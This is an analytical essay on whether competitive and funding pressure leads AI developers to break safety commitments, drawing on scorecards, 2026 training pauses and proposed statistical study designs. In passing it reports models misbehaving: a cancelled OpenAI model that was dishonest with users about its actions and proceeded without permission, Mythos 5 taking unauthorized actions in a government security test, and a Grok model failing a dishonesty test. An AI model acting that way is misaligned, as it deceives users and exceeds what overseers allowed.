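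None of the accounts of the eight cases links a lapse to a particular funding round. Gallagher relays a general argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, from July 2024, that investors and suppliers of computing power will not pay for billion-dollar training runs if safety commitments reduce the returns. That could be true even if lapses do not cluster around funding rounds, because a developer that constantly needs money is always under this pressure.

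In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the largest private developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company, were moving towards public share offerings expected to be among the largest ever. In early November, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that OpenAI's fundraising was falling short.

In September, OpenAI proposed raising $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since cut the target to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion of that by early December.

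Whether this amounts to heavy pressure depends on the measure. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, 80% more than it had forecast at the start of the year, but it still had over $100 billion in cash at the end of September. These figures come from *OpenAI烧钱远超预期，1.25万亿估值的上市计划会推迟吗？* (产经前哨, 2026), an AI-written article on a Chinese finance site that draws partly on reporting by the news service Cailianshe. At the $40 billion a year the article assumes for 2027, the cash would last about two and a half years, so OpenAI isn't short of money in the way that Rose's struggling airlines were. A shrinking funding round may still worry its managers, especially before a share offering.

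Anthropic's financial position is just as hard to summarize in one number. Mowshowitz calculates from its October filing that it had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion and had brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Measured by how long its cash would last, it was under no pressure. But it had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, roughly six times its cash, and it can meet those commitments only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep putting in money.

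Anthropic also had a reason to be frank about danger in the filing, because a company selling shares has to disclose its risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks. A share offering can therefore increase the pressure for revenue while making it harder for a company to stay silent about some safety risks.

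A developer can lapse without needing outside money, as Google did in two of the eight cases, but that need could still make a lapse more likely at OpenAI or xAI.

### How often a launch would come first by chance

Suppose a developer's rivals launch r models a year, at random. The chance that at least one launch falls in the 14 days before any given date is

1 − e^(−14r/365).

If rivals make 30 launches a year, about 68% of randomly chosen dates will fall within two weeks after a launch. With 12 launches a year, the figure is 37%. Lengthening the window to 30 days raises the first figure to 92%, so almost every lapse would seem to follow a launch even if the two were unrelated.

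Six of the cases in the table have a single date, and three of them came within 14 days of a rival's launch. At 12 launches a year, chance alone would produce three or more out of six about 39% of the time. The table therefore provides almost no evidence that launches cause lapses.

Adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek to the list of rivals changes the result. DeepSeek released its V2 model a week before GPT-4o, an updated V3 the day before Gemini 2.5 Pro, and V3.1 a week before Grok Code Fast 1. If these launches count, all six lapses came within 14 days after a rival's launch. But adding a company also raises the number of launches, and with 30 launches a year, all six lapses would follow one that closely by chance about one time in ten.

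There are reasonable arguments for including DeepSeek and for leaving it out. But a writer looking for a rival to blame can nearly always find one by waiting to see the lapses before deciding whether to include DeepSeek, how long the window should be, and which models are important enough to count.

Launches also tend to bunch together rather than fall at random. Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models between 8 November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its December index, and the index's publication. Bunching leaves long gaps between launches, so fewer ordinary dates have a launch just before them than the formula predicts. But a developer's own release is more likely than an ordinary date to fall inside a bunch.

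That matters because most of the lapses in the table occurred around releases. A developer can only fail to publish a system card on time when it has a model to release. If it tends to release models soon after its rivals do, perhaps because they all aim for the same season or the same new chips, its failures to publish cards will also tend to come soon after rivals' launches. This would happen even if the cause had nothing to do with competition, such as a manager's dislike of paperwork.

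### Counting the releases without a lapse

Testing whether rival launches make lapses more likely requires comparing the lapse rate for releases that follow a rival's launch with the rate for other releases, counting those where the developer kept its promises. In an invented example, developers make 40 releases in a year, 30 of them within two weeks after a rival's launch. Six of those 30 involve a lapse, as do two of the other ten. The lapse rate is 20% in both groups, so developers were no more likely to lapse just after a rival's launch, even though three-quarters of the lapses happened then.

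Competition might still have increased the total number of lapses in this example, if rivals' launches led developers to make more releases and one in five involved a lapse. Premise 2 could mean either this or that developers took less care with each release. Only the second suggests that a developer would have kept its promise if its rivals had launched fewer products that month.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 should be included in the count. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in November, and Altman responded with a "code red" memo, moving staff and computing resources to ChatGPT and postponing other projects, including advertising. Sun (2025) relayed a report by The Verge that OpenAI had moved the GPT-5.2 release date up from later in December to the 9th. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees reportedly asked for more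 time to improve the model, though not specifically to make it safer.

OpenAI denied that the memo determined the date. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, told reporters that the model had been in the works for many months (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Customers had been testing it for several weeks, so it must have existed in some form before the memo. But the memo could still have influenced when OpenAI launched it, so both accounts could be partly true.

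None of these reports identifies a safety promise that OpenAI broke in releasing GPT-5.2. Yet competitive pressure is better documented for this release than for any lapse in the table, through a memo, a reported change of date and reported objections from staff. A list of lapses alone would leave this release out. The memo is also less unusual as a sign of pressure than it seems, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reported that the company had declared a code red before.

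xAI provides a smaller example. Grok 4.1 came out during the same crowded weeks of November 2025, and its Thinking version scored 49% on the dishonesty test that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed in August. It was barely under the limit, and xAI may have aimed for exactly that. But xAI respected its threshold when four developers were launching models at once and had ignored it in a quieter month, the reverse of what premise 2 predicts.

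In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it had become worse in two respects, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). The model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. That same month, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from investors and released GPT-6 Astra without risk tiers. Its funding position was much the same in both cases, so funding alone can't explain why it took more care over one model than the other.

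The difference may be due to the kind of promise, since customers would notice GPT-6.1's faults but few would notice a missing risk tier. OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by cancelling GPT-6.1, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra. The case is still evidence against a simple version of premise 2, in which developers lower their standards whenever they are under financial or competitive pressure.

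Counting releases also requires checking them all equally carefully. Journalists and watchdogs pay most attention to prominent models, which developers often launch when competition is most intense. A missing report for a minor model in a quiet month may go unnoticed. Uneven scrutiny would make lapses appear to follow rival launches even if they were just as common at other times.

No known systematic study examines whether safety work suffers when rivals launch models. The White House scorecard by Wang and colleagues rates companies rather than individual releases. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) comes closest to a large sample. It examined 100 model cards and found that more than 90% covered the main technical categories, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. It did not record how long after a model's release its card came out or what competitors were doing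 at the time. Researchers could add the dates of model cards and rival launches from public announcements, then compare each developer's releases in busy and quiet periods for rival launches.

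## Developers that behave differently under similar pressure

Premise 3 of the argument from pressure is that developers under equal pressure lapse about equally. Two groups have scored developers against a common standard, and both found wide differences. In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley described how people decide whether an action comes from the person or from the circumstances. They ask whether others act the same way, whether the person acts that way in other situations, and whether the person does so repeatedly.

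Suppose an accountant files a client's tax return late. If nearly every accountant in town filed late that week, the tax office's website probably failed. If the others all filed on time, and this accountant also misses meetings and filed late last year, the accountant is probably at fault. A single late return from a usually punctual accountant suggests a temporary problem, such as illness.

For AI developers, Kelley's questions are whether most of them fail to keep the same promise, whether one that fails also neglects other promises, and whether it keeps failing. Comparing developers is useful only if they are under similar pressure. Even then, it can't reveal a poor safety culture that the whole industry shares.

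### Sixteen companies that made the same promises

The companies that signed the White House commitments promised nearly the same things, which makes them easier to compare. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted from the signed text. A company earned a point for each indicator it had published evidence of meeting by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

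OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Wang and colleagues report an average of 52% in the published abstract. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The scores vary widely, but much of the variation is between frontier developers and companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which mainly sell other software. The leaders' scores are close, with OpenAI earning 25 points, Anthropic 24 and Google 23. A one-point difference means little because the two scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of their decisions. Meta's lower score of 20 is harder to attribute to scoring disagreement.

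The six highest scorers are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. They include the companies competing hardest to build the best model, so that competition evidently doesn't produce the lowest scores. The six also have more staff to write documentation, and they may have promised what they were already doing. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged less than 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's existing practices better.

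The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but with eleven companies at zero and none above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21%.) The researchers counted only what companies had published, and a company may have good security but keep the details private so as not to help thieves. The low score is therefore evidence of secrecy more than of weak protection, and it does little to undermine the idea that competition encourages developers to guard their models from theft.

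Some of the high scores are equally hard to interpret. Companies that made no image or audio models automatically received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. The scores measure how many constructive steps each company documented, which can differ from how many promises it kept.

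### Nine developers graded by experts

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers fewer companies but more of what they do. Seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+) and averaged them.

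| Developer | Index score, summer 2026 | Change in grade since December 2025 | White House score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | None (C+) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ to C | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | None (C) | 77% (all of Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | D to D+ | 67% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D to D− | Did not sign |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | None (D−) | Did not sign |
| xAI | 0.65 | D to F | Did not sign |
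| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D to F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | 0.33 | New to the index | Did not sign |

OpenAI's fall is doubtful, because the institute's scorecard gives it a C and the accompanying text a C+.

Anthropic scored about four times as high as xAI. The experts also gave fairly consistent grades across the six areas, which is relevant to Kelley's second question. Anthropic came first in five of them, while xAI received a D or worse in all six. This favours the dispositional explanation, because a developer that had only run out of time to test one model would have done better in other areas, such as its rules for protecting employees who report problems.

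The changes in ranking over time give less support to safety culture as an explanation. Anthropic kept first place, but in about seven months Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and a safety culture should change more slowly than that. Some of the movement may come from changes to the index, which added indicators on serious incidents and military use and had one new expert on its panel. xAI also left the institute's questionnaire unanswered, which it had not done before.

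Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, although their overall grades ranged from C+ to D+. On Kelley's first question, this similarity suggests a shared cause. The other three companies had published their conditional wording about a year before Anthropic dropped its promise, which counts against one expert's claim that Anthropic's retreat undermined safety frameworks "across the board". They could still have taken the idea from Anthropic's 2024 footnote.

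Amazon and Microsoft also have safety frameworks, but the institute didn't grade them. Both can fund AI development with income from their large existing businesses, so they may be under less pressure. If they have not weakened their own promises, the retreat may be limited to the developers under the most pressure.

Keeping a promise to pause would probably set a developer back more than keeping any other promise. The wide differences between developers in the index include differences on many practices that are far less burdensome. Developers might therefore respond alike when keeping a promise would be ruinous, but differently when it would only be inconvenient. Premise 3 would then be roughly true for pauses but false for lesser commitments such as paperwork.

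### Other explanations for the spread

Developers that are behind may be under more pressure than those in front. In Armstrong's race model, the follower can overtake only by cutting its precautions. Most of the low scorers trail Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in capability, so their position might explain their grades even if their cultures are no different.

Comparing Meta with xAI helps a little, since both are American companies that trail the leaders and can raise very large sums. In summer 2026 Meta's score was twice xAI's, which their positions alone don't readily explain. A lasting difference in culture doesn't explain it well either, because xAI had ranked above Meta the previous December.

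Unequal resources could also explain some of the low scores. A small company can't afford as many testers as Google. Inflection, one of the first to sign the White House commitments, scored only 37%, and Microsoft had hired away most of its staff nine months before the cut-off. But resources don't explain the whole ranking, since Google and Meta are far richer than Anthropic and both scored lower.

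Practices that cost little and delay no launch are a better test, because a developer can't easily blame their absence on a lack of money or on the race. Of the nine developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details or published related rules. In governance, which includes these policies, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were in much the same position in the race, so the differences between them probably reflect how they choose to run themselves.

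Even here, a written policy is an imperfect guide to culture. The experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not treated whistleblowers in line with their stated policies. Meta, for instance, had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing it.

The index is also hard to apply to premise 3, because the premise is about lapses and the index mostly measures safety practices. The developers promised different amounts, but the experts graded them against absolute standards, so a developer that promised nothing could get an F without breaking or weakening a commitment. DeepSeek has no published framework to weaken, while Anthropic had promised more than most and lost credit for retreating from its commitments.

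The Seoul pledge allows a fairer comparison because every signatory promised a safety framework by the same date. Most produced one, but several did not. Writing one takes so little work that competition is a poor excuse for Mistral's failure to do so. But the signatories, which ranged from OpenAI to Samsung, were not all under the same competitive pressure.

Finally, the experts may have rewarded reputation, since they knew whose documents they were reading. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed. Openness also helped, as the five developers that answered the questionnaire have the five highest scores. Wang and colleagues left less room for reputation by scoring yes-or-no indicators, and they also placed Anthropic and OpenAI above Google, and Google above Meta. But both studies rely heavily on what companies publish, so a developer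 with a poor safety culture could score well in both if its documents were well written.

### Restraint in the spring and summer of 2026

Several developers gave up sales or time in 2026 while their rivals pressed on, so competitive pressure does not decide everything. Whether each case is a sign of a good safety culture depends partly on whether a government was responsible and whether the developer lost much by holding back.

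Anthropic's Mythos model could find unknown security flaws in almost every major operating system and browser and write working attacks on them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave access to selected organizations. In June the company released a more protected successor, Fable 5, to everyone. The Future of Life Institute recounts that within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

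Anthropic restricted Mythos before the order was issued, so the order can't explain that decision, though Anthropic may have expected officials to object to a wider release. Once the order was in force, outsiders couldn't have told whether Anthropic was holding back by choice or complying with it.

A more plausible explanation is that restricting Mythos cost Anthropic little. A contributor to *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, an online discussion, objected that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous for the public while trusting it to companies that were among its biggest potential customers. Anthropic could thus earn money and goodwill from Mythos without selling it to everyone. It also had a selfish reason to be careful, since a wave of attacks using Mythos would have damaged its reputation. It still gave up the sales it would have made from a public release, at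 least for a time.

A developer can withhold a strong model from its customers without slowing its work on the next one. In August, Anthropic said it did not plan to release another internal model, "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development more broadly.

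OpenAI slowed its development that month. It said its two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, the company had also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Many training and testing jobs for its Astra model were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

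OpenAI doesn't mention a government order, and going two weeks without this training is a real setback in a close race. But Altman said the break-in had forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Continuing as before could have led to a worse break-in.

Competition for staff may have encouraged the pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, fear of losing people to rivals made OpenAI more careful, although competitive pressure is usually offered as an excuse for lapses.

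In mid-August, Anthropic seemed less cautious than OpenAI because it saw no need for a pause of its own. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a security test by the British government's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, also reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

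Both companies had frightening incidents, and both stopped some training for a few weeks. The apparent difference in their character was largely a difference in what they had told the public. A situational explanation predicts this similarity in behavior, although here the situation led to caution.

Axios noted that by then every major developer had reported cyber incidents, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed pauses. The others may have been less careful, their incidents may have been less serious, or they may have paused without announcing it, as Anthropic did at first.

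### The slowdown in the autumn

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for it. Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier joint appeals, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed, and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

Government action is an obvious explanation for the timing. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that congressional elections were 51 days away, that legislators were demanding action, and that public restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that their statements would otherwise look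 like an election ploy or a bid to shape regulation in their favour.

Making these statements required almost no sacrifice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic committed itself to only the first of three steps, giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The second step required agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third required agreement with other governments. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The plan would relieve developers of competitive pressure, so supporting it doesn't show that they would resist that pressure on their own.

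Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute had made a similar complaint about calls for a pause. It said a pause would take effect only if well-funded developers in several countries stopped together on terms everyone could verify, and that no company promised to stop first.

The September statements are also weak evidence of differences between developers, because Musk's company, which had just received an F, endorsed the same idea as Anthropic. Seventeen days later, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Anthropic did carry out its own first step, and its evaluators had started work by the end of November.

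Altman also announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Giving up a share offering could be expensive. But OpenAI was struggling to raise money that autumn, and it would have had reasons other than safety to wait if it expected a disappointing offering.

The most substantial act of restraint was Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei disclosed the delay of at least six weeks on 30 November. The company wanted better protection for the model's weights and more confidence that the model would behave as intended. Amodei said that, unlike the pauses in August, the delay was not a response to any incident. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic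 had also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related work.

No known order required any of this. Political expectations may still have mattered. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) noted that control of Congress was about to change and demands for new restrictions were growing. Amodei used his essay to propose legislation, and his proposals were more credible coming from a company that had already slowed down.

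The effect of the delay is harder to determine. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up about half of Anthropic's lead. But the company's other research continued, so its overall progress slowed by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

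That estimate concerns danger and does not cover revenue. A product that arrives six weeks late could lose customers even if the underlying research has barely slowed. Investors do not seem to have expected much harm. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. But share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

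Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. This wait is shorter than the training delay but could matter more because it would recur with every new model. Lifland predicts that keeping the wait in place while AI increasingly automates its own development would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

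Outsiders can't tell what Anthropic would have done in those six weeks without the pause. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post about the announcement, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public deception. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could help settle this if they can see the original training schedule and publish what they find.

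The delay is the best evidence here that a developer can hold back without being forced to. But the effect of Anthropic's culture is hard to separate from that of its circumstances, because it announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when it had just raised a great deal of money. If circumstances explain developers' behavior, we would expect more caution at such a moment. The case for a difference in culture will be much stronger if Anthropic accepts a similar delay when it is short of money or a rival has overtaken it.

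### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A lapse under light competitive pressure is as informative as restraint under heavy pressure. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research aimed at controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a "Superalignment" team to do this work, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly rejected its requests for more computing power.

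Leike blamed OpenAI's priorities when he resigned. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* quotes him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. As one of the team's leaders, he was well placed to know. But he had lost an argument with the company and soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, so his account alone shouldn't settle the matter.

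OpenAI was under little pressure from rival models for most of the team's existence, because GPT-4 was generally regarded as the best available until early 2024. Rivals were catching up by the time Leike resigned, and OpenAI surely expected them to, but the fear of being overtaken is a weaker excuse for a company in the lead. OpenAI's more immediate problem was a shortage of chips, caused by enormous demand for ChatGPT. Any developer with so many customers would have been tempted to take computing power from long-term research. This explanation is also situational, but it attributes the pressure more to OpenAI's success than to competition.

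Kelley's first question has no good answer here, because no other leading developer had made a comparable promise. On the second, OpenAI had reportedly also launched GPT-4 Turbo without an internal safety review, which suggests the neglect wasn't confined to one team's budget. The third can be answered from the repeated refusals. If the anonymous accounts are accurate, the answers to the second and third questions make a stable set of priorities the more convincing explanation.

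It is less clear whether OpenAI has technically broken the promise. The company never published a schedule, and the four years do not end until July 2027. The 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, which is a small fraction of what it has now. In principle, OpenAI could still deliver the full amount at modest cost. That would satisfy the wording, but the researchers who needed the computing power in 2023 and 2024 would still have gone without it.

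OpenAI came first in the study by Wang and colleagues, who stopped collecting evidence seven months after the company disbanded the team. OpenAI missed five points, including one for empowering its trust and safety teams. Anthropic missed that point too, and only Google and Inflection earned it.

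## Comparing the same developer at high and low pressure

Anthropic and xAI differ in habits, money, staff, market position and much else, so comparing them can't show which difference made one lapse more often. Comparing a developer with itself removes most of these differences. If a developer lapsed at 40% of its releases under heavy pressure and at 20% of its others, a fixed culture could not explain the gap on its own. Hill and Stein similarly compared projects by the same scientist, and Rose compared each airline's lean years with its good ones. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI developers.

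### One row for every release

The researchers would start with a table with one row per release, including releases where the developer kept every promise. They would need a rule for choosing releases that doesn't depend on whether anyone complained. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, counts a model as frontier if it was among the top ten in training computing power when it was released. That rule is clear, but it could leave out smaller models that a developer had promised to test.

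For each release, the researchers list the promises due that day, using the text then in force. They should save the exact file they use, because developers sometimes change a document without renaming it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and found nine cases in which the developer had replaced a file with a changed one under the same web address or version label. Two people could therefore hold different documents with the same name.

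Coders then decide whether the developer kept each promise. A few rules would prevent most arguments:

- Mark each promise as kept, lapsed or not due. If an exception already in the text applied, the promise was not due.
- Count lateness from the due date, and check every release after the same interval, such as 90 days. Otherwise critics will have had longer to find fault with the older releases.
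- Have two people code every release separately and record their disagreements before they discuss them.
- Mark disputed cases, and run the analysis once counting them as lapses and once counting them as kept.

Wang and colleagues blame vague wording in the White House commitments for much of the disagreement between their scorers, so coders will also need specific criteria for each promise.

Zhu's results suggest that subtle categories are hard to code reliably. Second coders agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on whether a change to a framework was material. They agreed much less on whether the developer had announced the change, partly announced it or kept silent. Agreement on that question was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When the only choice was between silence and some kind of announcement, they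 gave the same answer 94% of the time, up from 76%. The second coders were all language models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, and no person apart from Zhu coded the changes.

The coders should not know what rivals were doing at the time. A coder who believes competition causes lapses may judge a borderline case more harshly after learning that a rival had launched a model the day before. A separate team can prepare a file for each release with the promises and the developer's documents but no news about competitors. Coders who follow the industry will still remember some dates, so after coding each release, they can guess whether pressure was high. If their guesses are no better than chance, the precaution worked.

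A separate team measures pressure, using only information from before the release. One measure is how far the developer trailed its best rival. In the weeks before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on Epoch AI's capability index and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6. The leading score was rising by about 14 points a year, which would put OpenAI about seven weeks behind. But the margins of error on the two scores overlap, so OpenAI may not have been behind.

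Launch dates also need checking. Epoch AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro under 31 March 2025, six days after Google first released it, which is enough to move a launch into or out of a two-week window. To measure financial pressure, researchers can use Epoch AI's database of revenue, funding, staff and computing power at many leading developers.

### The days before a lapse

Maclure and Mittleman (2000), in *Should We Use a Case-Crossover Design?*, describe a method they began developing in 1988 to find out what triggers heart attacks. They worried that healthy volunteers would make a poor comparison group, partly because people are less willing to give interviews on stressful days, so they decided to compare each patient with the same patient at an earlier time. Other researchers used the method to show that phone calls in cars increase the risk of a collision, and Maclure and Mittleman suggest it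 could also reveal what triggers engineering failures.

A case-crossover study of AI developers would test whether rivals' launches trigger lapses in safety commitments. For each lapse, researchers would check whether a rival launched a model in the two weeks before it, and then check an earlier two-week period for the same developer. The developer's culture and wealth would be much the same in both periods, so they could not explain a difference in how often rivals launched models.

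Suppose there are 12 lapses. For eight of them, a rival launched a model only in the period before the lapse, and for two, only in the comparison period. The other two drop out of the calculation because both periods had a launch or neither did. The odds ratio is 8 ÷ 2 = 4, so the estimated odds of a lapse are four times as high just after a rival's launch.

The effect is large, but the evidence for it is weak. If launches made no difference, each of the ten remaining lapses would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of eight or more heads in ten tosses is 56 in 1,024, or about 5.5%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this, so the exact p-value is about 0.11. The true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 39.

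To have an 80% chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 4, researchers would need about 20 lapses that differed between the two periods, or 24 lapses in all if the proportions stayed the same. Medical studies can be much larger. Maclure and Mittleman describe one in which 29 patients were heavy users of an asthma drug only in the year before a severe attack, and nine only in the year before that. The odds ratio was lower, at 3.2, but the evidence was far stronger.

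The comparison period must be a time when the lapse could have happened. Maclure and Mittleman criticize a study of racehorses that measured the risk of injury by the month, because a horse that runs twice as far in a month has twice as many chances to get hurt, even if it is no more fragile. Similarly, a developer can fail to publish a promised safety report only when it releases a model, so the right comparison is the two weeks before an earlier release that carried the same promise. Dilutions aren't tied to releases, so they can be compared with an ordinary earlier period.

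Industry growth can also make launches appear to cause lapses when they don't. Suppose 40% of the earlier periods and 60% of the later ones contain a rival's launch because launches have become more common. A launch would fall only in the later period in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases, and only in the earlier one in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The odds ratio would be 2.25 even if launches had no effect on lapses. Researchers could check for this by making the same comparison at developers that released models on similar dates and kept their promises.

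A case-crossover study can detect only pressure that varies over time. If rivals make 30 launches a year, nearly every 30-day period contains one, and only about 15% of lapses would show any difference between the two periods being compared. A developer that needs money all year would show no difference in that need between the two periods.

Researchers also cannot tell whether a rival's launch caused a lapse or only made it happen sooner. A developer might respond to the launch by releasing a model in May instead of June, but it would have omitted the safety report either way. Researchers would then wrongly attribute the missing report to the launch.

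Columbia Public Health's *Case-Crossover Study Design* says that researchers can also test whether a trigger is stronger for some people than for others, for example whether exercise is a stronger trigger for people with high blood pressure. A similar test for AI developers would be whether a rival's launch has more effect on a developer with weak internal controls. That comparison bears closely on the dispute over culture and circumstances, but dividing 12 lapses into two groups would leave too few in each.

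A single developer could be studied on its own if it had lapsed often enough. Maclure and Mittleman looked for triggers of 33 fainting episodes in Maclure's father, using his wife's diaries, and found none. No AI developer has close to 33 well-documented lapses.

### A constant for each developer

A developer that kept every promise under severe pressure would be strong evidence against the situational explanation, but it would not appear in a case-crossover study at all, because it has no lapses. A panel regression includes every release. A simple version is

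Lᵢᵣ = aᵢ + βPᵢᵣ + γCᵢᵣ + eᵢᵣ

Here i stands for the developer and r for the release. L is 1 if the developer lapsed at that release and 0 if it did not.

- aᵢ is a constant for each developer. It captures whatever stays the same from one release to the next, including a stable safety culture, a rich parent company or a habit of making vague promises.
- P is the pressure before the release, and β is how much the probability of a lapse rises with each unit of pressure. If P is 1 under high pressure and 0 under low pressure, a β of 0.2 means a rise of 20 percentage points.
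- C is the number of promises due, and γ is the effect of each additional one. A developer that promises more has more chances to lapse.
- eᵢᵣ is the remainder, which covers luck and anything else specific to that release.

An invented example shows why the developer's constant matters.

| | High pressure | Low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2 lapses in 10 releases (20%) | 3 in 30 (10%) |
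| Developer B | 15 in 30 (50%) | 4 in 10 (40%) |
| Both together | 17 in 40 (42.5%) | 7 in 40 (17.5%) |

Each developer's lapse rate is 10 percentage points higher under high pressure, but the difference appears to be 25 points when the two developers are combined. The extra 15 points arise because B lapses more often at any level of pressure and is also under high pressure more often. A regression with a constant for each developer gives the correct figure of 10 points.

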